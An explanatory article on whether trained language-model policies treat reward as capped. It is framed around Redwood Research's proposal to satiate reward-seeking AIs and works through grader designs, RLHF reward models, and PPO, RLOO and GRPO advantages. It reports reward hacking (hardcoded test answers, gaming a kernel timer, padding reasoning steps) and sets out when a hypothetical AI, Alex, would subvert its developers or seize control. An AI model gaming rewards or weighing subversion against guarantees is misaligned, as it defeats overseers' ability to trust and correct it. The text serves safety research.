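# Whether trained AI policies treat reward as a quantity with a maximum

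## Why a maximum reward matters for a reward-seeking AI

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at tasks and changing the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT use this method heavily. One worry is that a model may come to care about the score itself instead of the work it was supposed to measure. Researchers call such a model a reward seeker. In 2026 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed that developers handle some reward seekers by giving them the score they want. Whether that can work depends on whether such a model could ever have enough reward.

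### From a coding task to a reward

In one coding task, a developer asks a model to write a function that merges overlapping calendar appointments, and keeps ten hidden tests to check the result. The model produces text piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software running it draws one. The model, viewed as a rule for assigning probabilities to actions, is called a *policy*. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, from reading the request through drafting and running code to handing in the function. During training the policy usually makes several rollouts of the same task, which differ because the draws are random.

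The *grader* is whatever assigns the score. Here it is a program that runs the ten tests. For other tasks it may be an answer checker, a person, or a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how good a person would find the answer. The developer chooses how to turn the grader's judgment into a number, called the *reward*. It might be 1 when all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise, or it might be the fraction passed, so that seven passes give 0.7. The training program then adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make the better-rewarded rollouts more probable, by an amount that depends on the *advantage*, the difference between each reward and the expected one. None of this appears in the model's input, so its only information about the reward may come from text about how such training works.

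All the actions in the calendar rollout share one reward. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen calls such a set of actions an *episode* and notes that an episode need not match a transcript. If the developer asks the model afterwards to confess any cheating and scores the confession separately, the confession belongs to a second episode even though it is in the same conversation. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, had earlier described an episode as, roughly, the stretch of time over which training actively pressures a model to optimize.

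### Models that aim at the reward

A *reward seeker* chooses actions because it believes they will earn reward. In the calendar task, such a model might write code that handles empty calendars correctly because it expects a hidden test for them, while another model would write the same code because the user may well have an empty calendar. The evaluator Apollo Research notes that the main obstacle to finding reward seekers is that a model pursuing the grader's judgment behaves identically to one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

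Reward hacking is related to reward seeking but separate from it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) describes reward hacking as behavior that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. A model can do this out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" and never reasons about reward. A reward seeker, meanwhile, may never cheat if it expects the grader to reward honest work.

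Not all reward seekers want reward for its own sake. Carlsmith separates models that do from "schemers", which perform well in training to gain power later. The difference is important here because it is much easier to give a model a high score than lasting power.

Developers and outside evaluators both report signs of reward seeking. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen writes that current models routinely do things to score well, including writing the expected test answers into the code and playing down problems in their own work. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that training versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader would reward, including Anthropic's safety reports on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by the nonprofit METR. In one of their own examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number,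 stray metadata mentions a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports experiments in which versions of OpenAI's o3 sided with the grader more often as training went on.

Models differ in how often they cheat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used very hard hacking problems and planted an illegitimate shortcut in the surrounding test infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios in which agents could cheat on ordinary tasks.

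Such rates are weak evidence about motive. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more suggestive result from running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's drop would be expected if the model tracks what a tester will mark down, but also if it reads the extra line as a hint that cheating is unwelcome, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

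### The argument for satiation

In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen proposes giving a model so much of what it wants that it would not run a substantial risk to get more. He compares this to hunger. Almost anyone will lie or steal if that is the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can eat without doing either. Well-fed people still have the drive to eat, but it no longer controls their behavior.

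Mallen illustrates the idea with Alex, an AI from a 2022 story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In Cotra's story, Alex wants reward and sometimes undermines its developers to get more of it. The developers punish what they catch, which mostly teaches Alex to be harder to catch, and eventually it seizes control. In Mallen's version, the developers find out that Alex wants reward and give it some. After each task, they compute a training update using a reward of 1, unless they have caught Alex undermining their control. Alex happens not to care whether the updated copy is ever deployed, so they can leave the deployed model unchanged.

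In its simplest form the argument is that an AI which values reward between 0 and 1, and has a guarantee of 1, gains nothing by subversion and could lose what it has. Mallen's own numbers leave a little slack. He supposes that Alex would not give up a sure reward of 1 for anything that carries more than a 1% chance of ending with 0. Count a reward of 0 as worth 0 to Alex and a sure reward of 1 as worth 1, and let *v* be the worth of the best thing that Alex could get through subversion. If an attempt fails with probability *p*, and failure leaves Alex with 0, the attempt is worth

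(1 − *p*) × *v*

and Alex turns it down whenever this comes to less than 1. Since Alex turns down every attempt with *p* above 0.01, the product 0.99 × *v* cannot be greater than 1. So *v* is at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. What Alex could still gain is worth roughly 0.01, and what it would be staking is worth 1, about 99 times as much. If *v* were exactly 1, even the smallest risk would be too much.

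Mallen has the developers add a small bonus for good performance so that Alex keeps trying. If the bonus is given as reward, it can only motivate an AI that still puts some value on getting more than 1, so this slack is useful.

Suppose Alex has no guarantee and faces a hard task on which honest effort would bring an expected reward of 0.6. If successful subversion would bring a reward of 1, and *v* is 1, subversion becomes the better choice once its chance of success passes 60%. With the guarantee, that chance has to be at least 99%. The threshold is lower if Alex doubts that the developers will honor the guarantee. Under Mallen's rule, Alex cooperates as long as its chance of success is below 0.99 times its confidence that they will, so an Alex that is only 80% confident would attempt subversion once its chance of success reached about 79%. Mallen also warns that the guarantee doesn't protect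 against other, more ambitious aims that the AI may have alongside its wish for reward.

Mallen assumes that *v* is close to 1 for Alex, and the arithmetic doesn't show it. In a footnote to *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, he writes that Cotra's story leaves unclear how much it would take to satisfy Alex, and that his retelling assumes it would take little. He does offer a procedure for finding what would satisfy a real model, and Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests giving a model a motive during training that developers could satisfy later. Both ideas depend on developers being able to offer close to the most that the model thinks it could get. It is unclear whether a trained wish for reward would be like hunger, which stops when the stomach is full, or like many people's wish for money,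 which has no such limit.

### Four meanings of "reward has a ceiling"

The quick reason for thinking that *v* is close to 1 is that graders hand out scores between 0 and 1. But that is a fact about graders, and *v* is a fact about the model. The statement that reward has a ceiling can mean any of the following:

1. The reward has a ceiling: the grader never assigns a number above some value. In the calendar task the value is 1, and anyone can confirm it by reading the grader's code.
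2. The training objective has a ceiling: the quantity that the training program pushes upward has a largest possible value. This is a question of mathematics, and its answer can differ from the answer for the reward, because training programs often compare and rescale rewards before they use them.
3. The score that the model represents has a ceiling: the model has some notion of a top mark, whether as a number or as a state of affairs such as "all ten tests pass".
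4. The model's preference has a ceiling: above some level, the model is indifferent to getting more, or so nearly indifferent that it would take no real risk for it.

A model trained on rewards with a maximum may still want reward without limit. Suppose that two models are trained on the calendar task and thousands of similar ones, all with rewards from 0 to 1. One wants full marks (a bounded-score drive), and the other wants as much reward as possible (an open-ended drive). They act alike throughout training, because full marks earn the highest reward available. Suppose each then discovers a bug that lets it write any number into the place where the training program looks up the reward. Mallen expects a model that seeks the number used in training to exploit a bug of this kind, even if the tests fail. The model that wants full marks has no use for the bug if it is already guaranteed a reward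 of 1, but the other could write 1,000. If it values reward in proportion to the amount, its *v* is 1,000, and it would prefer subversion to the guarantee at any chance of success above 0.1%. Raising the guaranteed reward to 1,000 would not help for long, since the model could use the same bug to write a million.

Whether reward has a maximum also depends on what the model takes reward to be. Mallen counts as reward seekers both models that pursue the literal number and models that pursue something just upstream of it, such as performing well by the training criteria. A memory location can hold 1,000 as easily as 1, but a model that pursues passing ten tests can do no better than passing all ten.

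A model's preference for reward can also level off even if the reward itself does not. In a footnote to *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen describes a model that maximizes the expected value of *u*(return). Return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action, which in ordinary language-model training is the single reward at the end, and *u* is a bounded function such as a clamp or a sigmoid. A clamp set at 1 treats every larger reward as if it were 1, so a model with that preference would be satisfied with a reward of 1 even if the grader's scale ran to a million. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that keeps rising, but ever more slowly. A model with that preference would always want slightly more reward, but a guaranteed reward could still keep it from risking that reward for more, provided the guaranteed amount was high enough that the rest of the curve added no more than about 1% (Mallen's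 figure) of what the model stood to lose.

The satiation argument therefore needs a ceiling on the score as the model represents it and a ceiling on the model's preference for higher scores. The model must recognize the reward it receives as the top of the scale, or close to it. A model that receives 1 but believes the scale runs to 10 thinks it has a tenth of what it could have. The model must also care very little about any reward beyond that point. The grader's limits and the mathematics of the training objective do not directly enter into Alex's decision, but they determine what a model could have learned and which drives training could have favored. The discussion below covers the four ceilings in turn, starting with the numbers that graders assign.

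## Which training rewards have a maximum

Developers train language models on many different rewards, often several in one training run. Only some of these rewards have a theoretical maximum, and it may be one that no rollout can reach.

### Pass/fail checks and rubrics

The simplest grader compares a final answer with a known solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Every rollout with a correct answer therefore receives the maximum reward of 1, even if its reasoning is wrong. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a model whose reasoning arrives at −11 but whose final answer is 10. The rollout earns full reward because the grader checks only the final answer, which is correct.

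Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single right answer to check. For these, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a second language model decide which ones a response meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

reward = (weight of desired properties present + weight of undesired properties absent) / total weight

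Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to see a doctor, 3 for stating a maximum dose, and 2 for not recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. A response that omits only the dose earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7, and no response can earn more than 1. *MetaRubric* (2026) also divides by the maximum score, so a response that meets every criterion earns 1, whatever the weights. *V-Rubrics* (2026) combines a rubric score with a 0-or-1 mark for the final answer, using weights that add up to 1.

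Whether a rollout can reach a reward of 1 depends on the rubric and the grader. If two criteria conflict, such as one that requires brevity and another that requires a full list of side effects, 1 may be unreachable. A lenient grader makes 1 easier to reach. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models check its verdicts. In the medical tasks, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. A reward of 1 therefore means that the grader found nothing missing, and policies can learn to get it with incomplete answers.

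### Reward models trained on comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either of them a mark. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the usual reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number, *r*. The standard way of connecting these numbers to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

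*P*(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

If response A scores 3 and response B scores 1, the difference is 2 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 88%, and so do −7 and −9. The comparisons can't distinguish these cases, so the scores have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the constant added to the scores can even differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

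The formula that relates reward model scores to people's preferences has no maximum score. For any response, it allows another that people would prefer 88% of the time, which would score 2 points higher. The training loss doesn't set a limit either. If people always choose A over B, the loss on that pair is −ln *P*, where *P* is the predicted probability that they choose A. The loss is 0.127 when the scores differ by 2, 0.018 when they differ by 4 and 0.0003 when they differ by 8. A larger gap always lowers the loss slightly, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or something else in the data or training method limits it.

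A fixed reward model still has a highest score in a technical sense. Rollouts have a limited length and vocabulary, so the number of possible responses is finite (though extremely large), and at least one of them must get the highest score. Nobody knows which response that is or what it scores, and it could easily be a string of nonsense that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The same argument applies to any grader that always gives the same text the same score, so the existence of a best response is little evidence of whether a model could recognize one.

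### What a change of scale leaves alone

A developer could score the calendar task from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, or from −1 to 0. Let *R* be the reward for an episode, and replace it with *aR* + *b*, where *a* is positive and both constants are the same for every episode. Write E₁ and E₂ for the average under two policies. Then:

E₁[*aR* + *b*] − E₂[*aR* + *b*] = *a*(E₁[*R*] − E₂[*R*]),

and since *a* is positive, the left side is positive exactly when E₁[*R*] is greater than E₂[*R*].

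The policy that was better on the old scale is therefore better on the new one. A reward of 1 has no fixed meaning. In Mallen's story the developers guarantee Alex a reward of 1, which is full marks on a pass/fail task, but in some training setups (one appears below) a program that works but is too slow gets a 1. The change of scale does not affect whether a best attainable outcome exists. If no rollout can beat a reward of *M*, then none can beat *aM* + *b* on the new scale, and if every rollout can be beaten on the old scale, the same is true on the new one.

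The proof holds only if the constant *b* is added once per episode. If a developer adds 0.1 for every step of reasoning, a policy can collect more reward by taking more steps. The proof also fails for nonlinear transformations. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, so any transformation that preserves their order will do. That is enough for picking the best of several drafts, but reinforcement learning averages reward over rollouts, and a nonlinear transformation can change which policy has the higher average. Suppose one policy always scores 2 and another scores 0 or 5 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 2.5. After a sigmoid is applied to each score, the first has the higher average, 0.88 compared with 0.75.

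### Bounding a reward model's scores

Developers sometimes deliberately limit a reward model's score, because a policy that pushes the score very high has often found a flaw in the model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their own method subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt from the new response's score, then applies a sigmoid. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is the reward model's probability that the new response is preferred to the reference. It is always below 1, rising quickly at first and then flattening out.

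They give two reasons for wanting this shape. Reward hacking tends to occur at high scores, so the policy should have little to gain there. Very large rewards also disrupt the critic, a network that some training methods use to predict the reward. In their main experiment, they trained the small model Gemma2-2B with each method and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. With unbounded scores, the reward model's score kept rising while the answers got worse. By the end, the trained model's answers won only 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length, compared with 70.8% with the sigmoid. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic.

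Putting a hard ceiling of 5 on the reward, by replacing *r* with min(*r*, 5), also reduced reward hacking. But clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average produced a win rate of 0%. That cap rises with the average, so it can keep rising as the policy raises its reward model score. This may partly explain the failure, although rescaling by the highest score so far also has a moving maximum, and it reached a win rate of 67.0%.

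A bounded reward may also have no maximum that a response can reach. If the underlying score can always go higher, its sigmoid can too, by ever smaller amounts, so a model trained on that sigmoid may often have received a reward of 0.99 but never 1.

### Program speed and other open-ended measures

Some tasks have no obvious finishing point. A common example is speeding up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct kernel a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the kernel. A kernel as fast as the reference scores 1.3, one twice as fast scores 2.3, and the formula has no maximum.

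Speedup has a physical limit, since no program runs in zero time, but it is hard to guess where that limit is. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 120 times over standard code. One kernel ran 64 times faster because the model removed most of a large matrix multiplication, which was unnecessary. A cheating program can exceed the physical limit because the reward depends on the measured time. In early CUDA-L1 training runs, 82 of 250 kernels put work into extra queues of operations while the timer monitored only the main queue. The resulting reported speedup of 18 times was entirely artificial.

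For such reasons, many developers add a top. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, found that raw speedup let outliers dominate and favored kernels that were easy to speed up. They replaced it with four levels: −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it also takes over 5% less time than the ordinary version of the code, and 3 if it beats an automatically optimized version by the same margin. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for code that compiles, 1.0 for correct output and up to 1.5 for speed, so a kernel can earn at most 2.9. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speedup and stops counting at 16 times. The four designs treat the same achievement very differently. The speedups in this table are relative to whatever each design compares against:

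| Reward for a correct kernel | Twice as fast | 100 times as fast | Where the reward stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 plus speedup | 2.3 | 100.3 | Nowhere |
| 1.4 plus a capped speed bonus | 1.775 | 2.9 | 4 times as fast |
| Capped base-2 logarithm, before weighting | 1 | 4 | 16 times as fast |
| Four levels | 3 | 3 | Just over 5% less time |

A reward with a maximum need not reduce performance. When Dai and colleagues trained a version of their model on raw speedup, 60.4% of its kernels beat the automatically optimized code, compared with 96.8% for the version trained on the four-level reward. The four-level version's kernels were also faster on average, even though its reward did not increase beyond the 5% margin. How often training rollouts reach the maximum depends on where the developer sets it. In *AMDKernelVault*, typical speedups are well below the cap, so a policy trained with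 that reward would rarely have reached it.

In mathematical optimization, the highest value of a reward formula can be far above what any valid solution can earn. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, about how evenly one can split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets. The aim is to prove the smallest possible upper bound on a constant, and the reward is proportional to 1 divided by the bound. Their model lowered the bound to 0.380876. Mathematicians had already proved that the constant is greater than 0.379005, so the reward could rise by at most another 0.5%, and nobody knows how much of that is attainable. *CURIO* (2026) uses the reward 1/(10⁻⁸ + *r*) for the same problem, where *r* is the bound. The formula's highest value is 100 million, at *r* = 0, but the proved limit on the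 constant keeps the reward for any valid solution below 2.64.

### Sums and penalties

Rewards often have several parts that are added together. If each part has a maximum, the total can't exceed the sum of those maximums, and a rollout reaches that sum only if it can get the maximum on every part at once. Jia and colleagues add a judge's score between 0 and 1 to a pass/fail mark, so the total can reach 2. In another version, the judge ranks the correct rollouts for the same task against one another and adds between −0.5 and 0.5. The total can then reach 1.5, but only for a rollout that outranks all the other correct ones. If two flawless solutions tie and no other rollout is correct, each gets 1, so a flawless solution doesn't always earn the highest reward.

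Penalties can only lower a reward, and they leave its maximum unchanged if the best rollouts can avoid them. The 2026 kernel design with the logarithm subtracts a fixed amount if the code fails to compile and a further amount for failed tests. A correct program avoids both, so the maximum stays the same. A length penalty can't be avoided, because every passing rollout contains some text. Suppose the calendar task gave a reward of 1 for passing all the tests, minus 0.0001 for each piece of text in the rollout. The theoretical maximum would be 1, but reaching it would require a passing function with no text. The shortest passing rollout would earn the highest attainable reward, and a model could not easily determine whether it had found that rollout.

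### Steps, episodes and number formats

A limit on each step's reward does not limit the total. In 2013, DeepMind trained agents on Atari video games using clipped rewards, which counted any gain in points as 1 and any loss as −1, regardless of size. This put rewards from different games on a similar scale, but an agent could still keep collecting 1s until the game ended.

In language models, too, a limit on the reward for each step has failed to limit the total. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, typically with the probability that the step is correct, which cannot exceed 1. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the sum of these scores in training. On a question about a number sequence, the trained model padded its solution with steps that were just a single word or an emoji. A step reading "nothing"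 scored 0.13, and the total for the whole rollout was 146.42.

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and counts anything above zero as zero. The total then has a maximum of 0, which a solution reaches when every step scores at least the threshold, and padding cannot raise it. The other uses differences between neighboring steps' scores, so most of the terms cancel in the sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also limits the total to at most 0, by giving each step the logarithm of its probability of being correct. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each total about −1.05 and five such steps about −0.53, so extra steps lower the total. *Stop Summation* (2025) scores a solution by its worst step, so the whole solution has the same maximum as a single step.

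A sum of rewards can also have a limit if each reward is capped and later rewards count for less. In *Kevin*, the model revises its kernel over four turns. The reward for a turn is its own score plus the scores of later turns, with each later score multiplied by 0.4 for every turn of delay. If a kernel's score were capped at *c*, the first turn could earn at most *c*(1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064), or 1.624*c*. With endless turns, the limit would be about 1.667*c*. *Kevin* does not cap the score, so the total has no cap either.

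Finally, the number format a computer uses to store rewards limits how large they can be. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can be no larger than about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Switching to a 64-bit format would raise the largest reward that the speedup formula could record, but the maximum on the calendar task would still be 1 because that limit comes from the task itself. Number formats can also create a maximum where the mathematics has none. A sigmoid never mathematically reaches 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 once its input passes about 17, so all responses above that point receive the same reward.

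## How baselines and normalization make reward relative

A reward of 1 on the calendar task can reinforce a rollout strongly, slightly or not at all, depending on what the policy tends to earn on that task. Before using a reward, the training program normally subtracts this typical reward from it, and some programs then rescale the difference.

### The policy-gradient update

Take a single task. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy produces rollout *y*, and let *R*(*y*) be the reward for it. The expected reward is

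*J* = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*),

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts. The training program needs the gradient ∇*J*, which is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to raise *J* fastest. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) derives it with a method that Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

The reward for a given rollout stays the same when the parameters change, so only the probabilities contribute:

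∇*J* = Σ *R*(*y*) ∇π(*y*)

No program can sum over every possible rollout, but it can sample some. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(*y*) = π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*), which turns the sum into an average over rollouts drawn from the policy:

∇*J* = E[*R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)]

The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the pieces of text the model wrote and of the environment's responses, such as the output of a test run. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. The program therefore samples rollouts, computes for each one the parameter change that would make its text more probable, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results.

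### What a baseline changes

Now subtract a number *b*, the baseline, from every reward. The expected update changes by the average of *b* ∇log π(*y*), and this average is zero:

E[*b* ∇log π(*y*)] = *b* Σ π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) = *b* Σ ∇π(*y*) = *b* ∇(Σ π(*y*)) = *b* ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so subtracting the same baseline *b* from every rollout's reward doesn't change the expected gradient. The proof also holds if *b* differs from task to task or depends on the text written so far. But *b* must not depend on the action whose advantage is being computed, because it could not then be factored out of the sum.

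A policy with only two possible answers shows what happens to individual updates. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability 0.3, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of that answer. For this parameter ∇log π is 0.7 for the right answer and −0.3 for the wrong one. The reward is 1 or 0, and a positive update makes the right answer more likely:

| Baseline | Update after a right answer (30% of draws) | Update after a wrong answer (70% of draws) | Average update |
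|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 100 | −69.3 | 30 | 0.21 |

With a baseline of 100, the program discourages every answer it draws, right or wrong. Over many draws the policy still moves the right way at the same average speed, but the updates would be too noisy for real training. With a baseline of 0.3, which is the expected reward, the updates vary less than with no baseline, and wrong answers also provide information. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that, under suitable conditions, the expected reward is the baseline that minimizes this variation. Subtracting the expected reward from the actual reward gives the advantage.

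Subtracting the baseline also removes any constant that the grader adds to all scores for a task. This is useful for reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no natural zero.

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, once with raw rewards and once with advantages computed within groups of eight rollouts. All three models had higher average scores on five English mathematics benchmarks when trained with advantages (26.5 versus 22.6, 38.3 versus 30.9, and 20.2 versus 19.0). The advantages were also rescaled, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

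### A learned value model: PPO

The expected reward is unknown, and training methods differ mainly in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic, also called a value model, to predict it. Given the text so far, *s*, the value model outputs *V*(*s*), the total reward it predicts from that point on. PPO usually turns these predictions into advantages with a formula called generalized advantage estimation, which *DAPO* (2025) sets out as follows:

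δ_*t* = *r*_*t* + γ*V*(*s*_*t*+1) − *V*(*s*_*t*)

*A*_*t* = δ_*t* + γλ δ_*t*+1 + (γλ)² δ_*t*+2 + …

Here *r*_*t* is the reward at step *t*, γ discounts later rewards (language-model training often sets it to 1, meaning no discount), and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each δ measures how much the estimate of total reward rises or falls after a step.

Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 when the policy starts the calendar task and 0.8 once the policy has drafted a sensible merging loop. The finished function passes and earns 1. If we treat the rollout as two steps with γ = 1, the two δ's are 0.3 and 0.2. If λ is 0, those are the advantages. If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each step's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before that step, which gives 0.5 and 0.2. In both cases, the reward of 1 reinforces the second step less than the first because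 success was already likely by then.

A low λ reduces noise but relies more on the value model, whose errors then bias the update. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B models on human preferences with four values of λ and found that the reward got worse as λ fell from 1 to 0. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. At the common setting of 0.2, raising the probability of a piece of text from 0.01 improves the training objective only up to 0.012. In the *Back to Basics* experiments, this limit applied less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference.

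### The mean of the other rollouts: RLOO

A value model is often about as large as the policy, so it is expensive to train and run. Ahmadian and colleagues proposed using a simpler method on language models, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The policy makes *G* rollouts of the same task, and the baseline for each one is the average reward of the others:

*A*_*i* = *R*_*i* − (sum of the other *G* − 1 rewards) / (*G* − 1)

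As Lambert explains, leaving out the rollout's own reward makes its baseline independent of what the policy did in that rollout, as the proof above requires. Including it does little harm. If μ is the mean of all *G* rewards, then *R*_*i* − μ is (*G* − 1)/*G* times the RLOO advantage. With eight rollouts, every update shrinks by an eighth, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO outperformed PPO on all the datasets they tried. They attribute this to pretraining, which already concentrates a language model's probability on a few sensible continuations, so the noise that PPO was built to suppress is less of a problem.

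### The group mean and standard deviation: GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also samples a group of rollouts for each task. It subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation, σ:

*A*_*i* = (*R*_*i* − μ) / σ, where σ = √(average of (*R*_*j* − μ)² over the group)

All the text in a rollout gets the same advantage. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a reward model. It argues that because developers train reward models to compare answers to the same question, policy training should also use their scores as comparisons.

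### Eight rollouts of one task

Suppose the policy attempts the calendar task eight times with the pass/fail reward and passes once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. GRPO gives the success an advantage of 0.875/0.331, about +2.65, and each failure −0.125/0.331, about −0.38. RLOO subtracts the mean of the other seven rewards, which is 0 for the success and 1/7 for each failure, so the success gets +1 and each failure gets −1/7.

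Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give formulas for any number of passes. If a fraction *p* of the group passes, GRPO gives each pass √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each failure −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). RLOO gives them *G*(1 − *p*)/(*G* − 1) and −*Gp*/(*G* − 1). For eight rollouts the results are:

| Rollouts that pass | RLOO: pass | RLOO: failure | GRPO: pass | GRPO: failure |
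|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Every pass in this table earned the same reward of 1 for passing the same ten tests. Under either method, the only pass in a group gets seven times the advantage of each pass in a group with seven. When all eight pass, the policy has earned the maximum reward eight times and the program changes nothing. As a policy learns a task, it moves down the table, and the program eventually stops reinforcing the behavior it strongly reinforced at first.

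*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that in GRPO, the advantages in each group add up to zero. A policy therefore can't get a positive advantage on every rollout in a group, however well it does. PPO's advantages don't have to add up to zero, because its baseline comes from the value model instead of the other rollouts. If the value model predicts 0.9 and all eight rollouts pass, each gets an advantage of about +0.1 (with λ = 1). But if the policy always passes a task, a value model that keeps learning will raise its prediction for that task, and the advantage will shrink toward zero.

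### What division by the standard deviation removes

Suppose the developer scores the task as 0 or 100. One pass in eight now gives a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 33.1, and the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38. In general, replacing every *R* in the group with *aR* + *c*, for positive *a*, multiplies both *R* − μ and σ by *a*, so their ratio stays the same. RLOO removes only *c*, so its advantages scale with *a* and are +100 and −14.3 on the new scale.

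GRPO gives the same advantages even when rewards differ very little. If seven rollouts earn 0.98 and one earns 1.00, the mean is 0.9825, the standard deviation is 0.0066, and the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38 (ignoring the stabilizing constant). RLOO would give the best rollout only +0.02. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that this is a problem when graders' scores are noisy estimates. If the gaps between rewards are no larger than the noise, GRPO still produces full-sized advantages, but their signs depend on chance. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of tasks avoids this because groups with tiny differences then get tiny advantages. The paper reports advantages of 2.47 and −0.35 for one rollout slightly above seven others because it computes the standard deviation with *G* − 1 instead of *G*.

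*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two rollouts, normalization keeps just the sign of the difference between their rewards. The better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards were 0.6 and 0.5 or 1,000 and 0.

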